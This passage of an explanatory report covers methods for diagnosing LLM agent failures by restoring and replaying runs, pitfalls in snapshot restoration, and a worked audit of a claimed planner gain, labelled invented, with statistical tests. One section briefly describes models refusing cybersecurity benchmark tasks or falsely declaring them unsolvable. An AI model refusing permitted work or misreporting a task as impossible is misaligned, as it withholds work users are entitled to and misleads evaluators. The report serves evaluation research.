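An edit can also make a run succeed by adding information the original run never had. A message with the correct leap-year rule might make run D succeed if inserted at almost any point, so that success alone would not show that the comment caused the failure.

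Three recent methods use restored runs in different ways.

| | *DoVer* | *REFLECT* | *Who&When Pro* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | A failed run | A failed run | A successful run |
| Change | New instruction or plan at the suspected step | Repair message that fits the diagnosis | One deliberate error |
| Result it looks for | Success, or progress towards it | Success | Failure |
| Use of the result | Test the diagnosis and repair the run | Improve the diagnosis | Create a failed run with a known cause |

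In *DoVer*, an LLM divides the log into trials, each beginning with a new plan. It names a suspected mistake in each trial and writes a better instruction or plan. The software restores the run at the suspected mistake, inserts the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times for each edit. Ma and colleagues call a diagnosis validated if at least two of the three continuations succeed. They call it refuted if the agents mostly follow the edit but make little or no progress, and inconclusive if, for example, the agents do not follow it.

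| Tasks | Edited trials | Continuations that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, other easy questions | 63 | 27.5% | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

On a set of school mathematics problems with another agent framework, 49% of the continuations succeeded.

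Ma and colleagues read the inconclusive trials and found that the web surfer could not jump to the bottom of a page or process PDF files. After they added these abilities, *DoVer* could solve three cases that had been inconclusive.

The "validated" rates are harder to interpret, because the main results do not include unedited continuations. Ma and colleagues compare *DoVer* with two methods that revise the answer at the end of the run, neither of which rescued any of 26 failed runs. That does not show how often the agents would have succeeded from the restored point without help. If the chance were 30%, a useless edit would still pass the two-out-of-three test in

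3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 22%

of cases. With a chance of 10%, the figure would be 3%.

The test can also wrongly rule out a fault as a cause of the failure. If either of two faults would have been enough to make the run fail, the run still fails after one is corrected. In 34 of their 95 runs, Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault that also led to the failure.

*DoVer* judges a diagnosis by whether the edited run does better. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the result to improve the diagnosis. It selects a suspect step, replays the run with a repair message and checks whether the outcome changes from failure to success. It then compares the two outcomes to refine its choice of step. On four benchmarks, it located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same model as auditor, with the largest gains on structured tool-use traces. Pakhomov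 and Nijkamp note that Lin and colleagues also tried placebo messages and repairs at the wrong step, which can show whether a message would have helped at any step.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) instead starts with a successful run, replays it exactly up to a chosen step, inserts an error and lets the system continue. It keeps only the runs that then fail, according to *ReCast*. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, with 18 types of error. Because the altered agent and step are known for each run, methods for locating errors can be tested without relying on an annotator's opinion.

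Inserted errors may differ from the ones agents make by themselves. Chance failures can also make a harmless error look like a cause. Suppose an agent would normally succeed in 80% of continuations from the chosen step. If the developers inserted a harmless error and ran one continuation, the agent would still fail 20% of the time, and the error would then enter the dataset as a cause. Keeping only the failures also removes the cases in which the agent recovered. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), which alters the documents that a question-answering agent retrieves, keeps those cases as evidence of how well the agent copes with faults.

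### Identical snapshots that did not match the original run

All of these experiments assume that the restored run is equivalent to the original. A common check is to restore a snapshot several times and compare the copies, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that copies can agree perfectly with one another and still differ from the original.

One experiment used a simulated environment in which tools fail at random, with a fixed script in place of a model. From each of 24 states, it continued the live run and also restored five copies of a snapshot. The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states. They differed from the live run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Unrelated runs would be expected to differ in about 11 and 20 states, respectively.

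The cause was that the snapshot did not save the live run's position in its sequence of random numbers. A program's "random" numbers follow a fixed sequence set by a starting value, called the seed. The live run had already used part of its sequence by the time of the snapshot, but every copy started from the same earlier point. All five copies therefore had the same tool failures as one another, but often not the same ones as the live run.

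| How the state was restored | States that differed from the live run (5% failures) | States that differed from the live run (20% failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot and same seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Snapshot and position in the random sequence | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Replay of the recorded steps from the start | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The final grade never differed in this experiment, because the script retried each failed tool until it worked. An analyst who compared only the grades would have missed the problem. Because the grades did not differ, the experiment also does not show that bad restoration has changed any published conclusion about a model. Unlike the script, a model might react to a tool failure by choosing a different plan.

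A restoration can also fail without an error message. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into place, but the program kept using the databases it already had in memory. They noticed only because they compared the restored contents with the saved ones.

Shen and colleagues replayed the recorded commands and compared each new output with the original. They could reconstruct 74% of the runs this way and dropped the rest, which printed values that changed from one execution to the next. Their results therefore apply to runs that replay cleanly.

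### A demanding standard for hosted models

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard. Anyone who blames a failure on something in the agent's history should either continue the agent from a restored state with only that item changed, or use a method that has proved accurate on cases tested this way. They should also measure and report how often restored runs agree with live runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no such rate reported for any of the intervention methods they examined, including the three in the table above.

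The agreement can be exact, with every call and result the same, or statistical, with success rates that match within a margin set in advance. Exact agreement may be impossible with a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers, because its replies can vary even at temperature zero. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model, and none of the four pairs of replies they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Four pairs is a very small sample, but the result fits earlier findings about hosted models.

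Statistical tests can show that two success rates agree, but they need many runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimate that a study they have planned but not carried out would need about 1,500 independent pairs of runs to show that two rates are within 5 percentage points of each other. Few developers would pay for that to explain one failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also have not yet applied the full standard themselves.

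A developer who uses a hosted model can still usefully compare edited and unedited copies by starting both from the same restored state. Any flaw in the restoration then affects both groups, so the difference between their results fairly estimates the edit's effect in that state. This difference is weaker evidence about the original run, because the restored state may not match the original state.

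### When are labels enough?

Labels are enough for purely descriptive claims, such as how many runs ended without a test. They also work well for choosing which traces to read. If a label suggests an easy repair, the developer can make it and rerun the benchmark, which is itself an experiment. For example, Ma and colleagues did not need a precise theory of blame to give the web surfer a way to reach the bottom of a page.

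Labels alone are not enough to show that a certain mistake causes 40% of failures, or where a system should restart its runs. Even an obvious label such as "memory kill" can mislead, since most of the tasks that crashed under Anthropic's tightest limits would have failed anyway.

For a large collection of runs, testing a random sample is a reasonable compromise. Suppose a judge attributes 400 failures to outdated comments. The developer restores a random 30 of these runs and continues each one several times with and without a corrected comment. The correction raises the average pass rate from 20% to 50%. Correcting the comments would therefore turn about 120 of the 400 failures into passes, in addition to those that would have passed on another attempt anyway. The margin of error depends mainly on how much the 30 runs differ.

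## How would the checks be applied to one claimed gain?

Restoring and rerunning agents to explain a result takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to start with checks that need only the existing traces, then run new experiments on whatever they leave unexplained. The audit below follows that order. Its two systems, benchmark and numbers are all invented.

System A writes one repair for a software bug and submits it. System B uses the same model but adds a planner, a verifier that runs the visible tests, up to three attempts, and a fallback to a second model after the third rejection. On 200 tasks, A passes 100 (50%) and B passes 124 (62%). B's developer claims that planning improves software repair by 12 percentage points.

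The gain is 2.4 standard errors even if the two sets of results are independent, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. But B has three additions besides the planner, and any of them could have raised its score.

### Preparing the traces

Dubois and colleagues divide log analysis into seven steps. Applied to this audit, they are:

1. Define the purpose, which is to find out whether the planner explains the gain.
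2. Put the 400 traces (one per system and task) into a database.
3. Explore them by reading some passes and some failures from each system.
4. Refine the question into something countable, such as how many passing repairs the second model wrote.
5. Build a scanner, which is a program or an LLM prompt that searches every trace for one pattern.
6. Validate the scanner against labels that people have given to a sample of traces.
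7. Use the results to flag runs or compare the systems.

Validation can also change the analyst's definition of what to count. In their example, a model scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, and the traces suggested it was refusing some tasks. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed refusals worded differently, so they built an LLM scanner. While checking its labels, they noticed models that gave up by calling a task unsolvable, and widened their definition of refusal to include these cases.

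Their example leaves incomplete runs out of the database. An audit of a claimed gain should include these runs, because crashes and timeouts could explain the gain.

### The source of B's answers

A search for calls to the second model shows that the fallback wrote 14 of B's 124 passing repairs. These passes count for the system but not for the planner, because the second model never receives the plan.

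The fallback can account for at most 14 of the 24 extra passes, and probably fewer, since A may have solved some of the same tasks. At least 10 must come from something else. If the fallback had produced only one or two passing repairs, nearly the whole gain could still be due to the planner at this stage of the checks.

Dropping every task on which the fallback ran and comparing the systems on the rest would favour B, because the fallback runs only after B's main path has failed its own check three times. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers measure the effect of agent components, gives an extreme example of this kind of selection. In the example, a component does nothing, half of all runs succeed by luck, and the component happens to switch on only in the successful ones. Comparing those runs with independent runs of the plain system would show a gain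 of 50 points.

### The same limits for both systems

In the traces, 19 of A's runs ended at its 40-step limit, while B allows 80 steps per attempt. The developer restores those 19 runs and lets them continue to step 80. Six pass, which raises A's total to 106. The other 181 runs stay as they were, so A does not get a second attempt at any task. If none of the 19 had passed, the developer could have ruled out the step limit as an explanation.

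Zhang describes a study by Hajimiri and colleagues that gave a plain web agent 15 steps instead of 10 and trimmed its page descriptions. The agent matched or beat three augmented agents overall, often with fewer tokens.

The size of a gain can also depend on a limit that both systems share. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one scaffold on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks. One configuration shortened old tool results as the context window filled up, and intervened when the agent repeated itself. With a window of 20,480 tokens, it solved 72 tasks and the other configuration solved 43. With 262,144 tokens, their results were close. B's developer should therefore repeat the comparison with higher limits before claiming that planning helps in general.

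### Corrected grades

Two reviewers now check all 400 final submissions without knowing which system wrote them or how the benchmark graded them. On a larger benchmark, they would check a weighted sample. For A, they change four fails to passes and one pass to a fail, which brings its total to 109 passes. For B, they change two fails to passes and five passes to fails, which brings its total to 121. None of B's seven changes involves a fallback answer.

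Checking only the failing grades would have put the scores at 110 and 126, and checking only the passing grades would have put them at 105 and 119. Either check alone would have left a larger gap than the full audit does.

B may have more false passes because it retries until a repair passes the visible tests, and some wrong repairs that pass those tests also pass the hidden ones. The audit would have strengthened the developer's claim if it had removed as many passes from A as from B, or had found more wrongly failed repairs in B.

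### The same attempts and the same selection

A then gets B's verifier and up to three attempts, and the model sees the same test failures after each rejection. A's existing runs serve as the first attempts, and the reviewers grade the new repairs by the corrected standard. With these changes, A reaches 117.

| Comparison | A passes | B passes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As announced | 100 | 124 | 24 tasks (12 points) |
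| Same step limit | 106 | 124 | 18 tasks (9 points) |
| Corrected grades | 109 | 121 | 12 tasks (6 points) |
| Same attempts and selection | 117 | 121 | 4 tasks (2 points) |

The reductions of 6, 6 and 8 tasks depend on the order of the checks because the factors overlap, so they do not measure each factor's share of the gain. The final gap of four tasks would be much the same in any order.

Even with three attempts each, A averages 20,000 tokens per task and B averages 28,000, partly because of the planner. B therefore uses 1.6 million more tokens to get four additional passes, or 400,000 per additional pass.

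If A had stayed near 109, extra attempts would have explained little of the gain, and the planner would have been a much better explanation. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026) reports a similar result for a real agent that turns questions into database queries and corrects them after errors. Using the correction budget to sample more answers instead lowered performance by 10% to 11%, so correction did more than provide extra chances. Removing the detailed guidance about the database's structure lowered performance by only about one point, so most of the benefit of correction came from noticing the error and trying again.

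### Are the last four tasks more than chance?

The remaining comparison is paired, because both systems attempted the same tasks.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 109 | 8 | 117 |
| A fails | 12 | 71 | 83 |
| Total | 121 | 79 | 200 |

McNemar's exact test uses only the 20 tasks on which the systems disagree. If neither system had an advantage, each would be equally likely to win any of these tasks, like 20 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8, in either direction, is

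*p* = 2 × [C(20, 0) + C(20, 1) + … + C(20, 8)] / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.50.

A split this uneven would happen by chance about half of the time. B would have needed to win at least 15 of the 20 disagreements to reach the usual threshold of 0.05 (*p* ≈ 0.04). A more lopsided split can reach it with fewer disagreements. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test with an example in which one method wins 8 tasks and the other wins 1, which also gives *p* ≈ 0.04.

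This result does not show that the planner is useless, because the 95% interval for B's advantage runs from about −2.4 to +6.4 points, and many developers would be glad to have 6 points. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) describes its own non-significant results as a finding that "leaves uncertainty rather than establishing equivalence", and the same description fits here. In one of its four planned comparisons, six tasks improved and none got worse, which gives *p* ≈ 0.03 alone but about 0.13 after correction for four tests. B's developer would need the same correction if they tested the planner separately on several types of bug.

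The planner may not have harmed the eight tasks that only A solved, either. Zhang points out that if two systems each solve a task half the time, the first will succeed and the second will fail in 25% of independent paired runs. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), one coding agent had both successes and failures on 35 of 128 tasks over eight runs. The developer could run the three-attempt version of A a second time and count the tasks on which the two runs have different outcomes. If there are about 20, as many as in the comparison with B, the differences between A and B are weak evidence about the planner's effect.

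If the two systems' results differ on 10% of tasks, an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point advantage requires about 2,000 pairs of runs. Ten runs of each system on all 200 tasks would be enough for a conclusion about those tasks. Jarmak limits the conclusion of a similar comparison, with three runs of each of five tasks, to those five tasks. A claim about software repair in general requires treating the tasks as a sample from a larger population, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) does, so rerunning the same 200 tasks is no substitute for adding new ones.

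The tasks may also be less independent than the test assumes. In Lewis's comparison, the rise from 43 to 72 solved tasks had *p* < 0.0001 when each task counted separately, but it was no longer significant when Lewis compared whole repositories and corrected for multiple tests.

### Testing the planner itself

A and B still differ in two components, the planner and the fallback, so the developer could not attribute even a clear 2-point advantage to the planner alone. The next experiment should remove only the planner from B, and the developer should rerun the full version of B at the same time. CheckerBench reports that removing its agent's skill library lowered the pass rate from 39.67% to 8.33%. It does not attribute the whole drop to the missing library, because the full system had been run earlier, under different conditions.

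If B does worse without the planner, a placebo can test whether the content of the plans matters. The placebo could be a plan of similar length for a different bug. The developer's claim would gain support if runs with the real plan beat both the placebo runs and runs with no plan.

Replay is most useful for learning how a plan helps. The developer can restore copies of each run to the point just after the planner finishes, delete the plan from half of them, and let them all continue. The sample should include tasks that B failed as well as the 12 that only B solved, since B probably solved some of those 12 by luck.

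The copies have to run to the end. Zhang cites an experiment by Gonuguntla that tested a shortcut, in which the analyst changes one step in a recorded run and assumes the rest would have stayed the same. The change in that experiment was a switch to another model, after which only 3% of the recorded states remained valid. The method mispredicted every outcome that mattered for success.

Someone choosing between the two products may not need these experiments, because B as sold solves more tasks than A as sold. But this buyer should also know about the third option, A with three attempts and the verifier, which achieves 117 passes at a lower cost.

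### What to report

Published evaluations often omit what a reader would need to repeat this audit. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored papers on their disclosure of five items: the benchmark version, the scaffold and its stopping rule, the model settings (including how the system combines several attempts), the cost, and the number of failures of each type. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, and none disclosed the cost. One person did all the scoring, so another auditor might get somewhat different figures.

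Every rate should also be reported with its denominator. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports that 9.5%, 9.5% and 21.4% of three agents' reports were accepted under reviewers' criteria. On the 70 prompts for which all three agents had grades, however, the cases where only one of any two agents' reports was accepted split evenly between the two. If the split was exact, the agents had equal acceptance rates on those prompts, and the 12-point gap must come from the other prompts. He and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping all 300 tasks in the denominator and counting refusals as failures.

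For the paired comparison, *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark on designing scientific instruments, gives both the number of disagreements and the *p*-value, so readers can see how few tasks a difference may depend on. A report on systems A and B could fit in one table.

| Quantity | Denominator | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 14 passes from the fallback | B's 124 original passes | That the planner's path wrote every passing answer |
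| 6 more passes for A at B's step limit | A's 19 runs that reached the old limit | That B's design explains the whole 24-task gap |
| Grade changes: A +4 and −1, B +2 and −5 | 200 submissions from each system | That the original grades treated both systems alike |
| With equal attempts and selection: A 117, B 121 | All 200 tasks | That a single agent needs the planner to get past 109 passes |
| B alone solves 12, A alone solves 8 (*p* ≈ 0.50; interval −2.4 to +6.4 points) | 200 paired tasks | A 12-point advantage for the planner and fallback together on this benchmark |
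| 20,000 tokens for A with three attempts, 28,000 for B | Average over all 200 tasks, including discarded attempts | That B's last four passes came at no extra cost |
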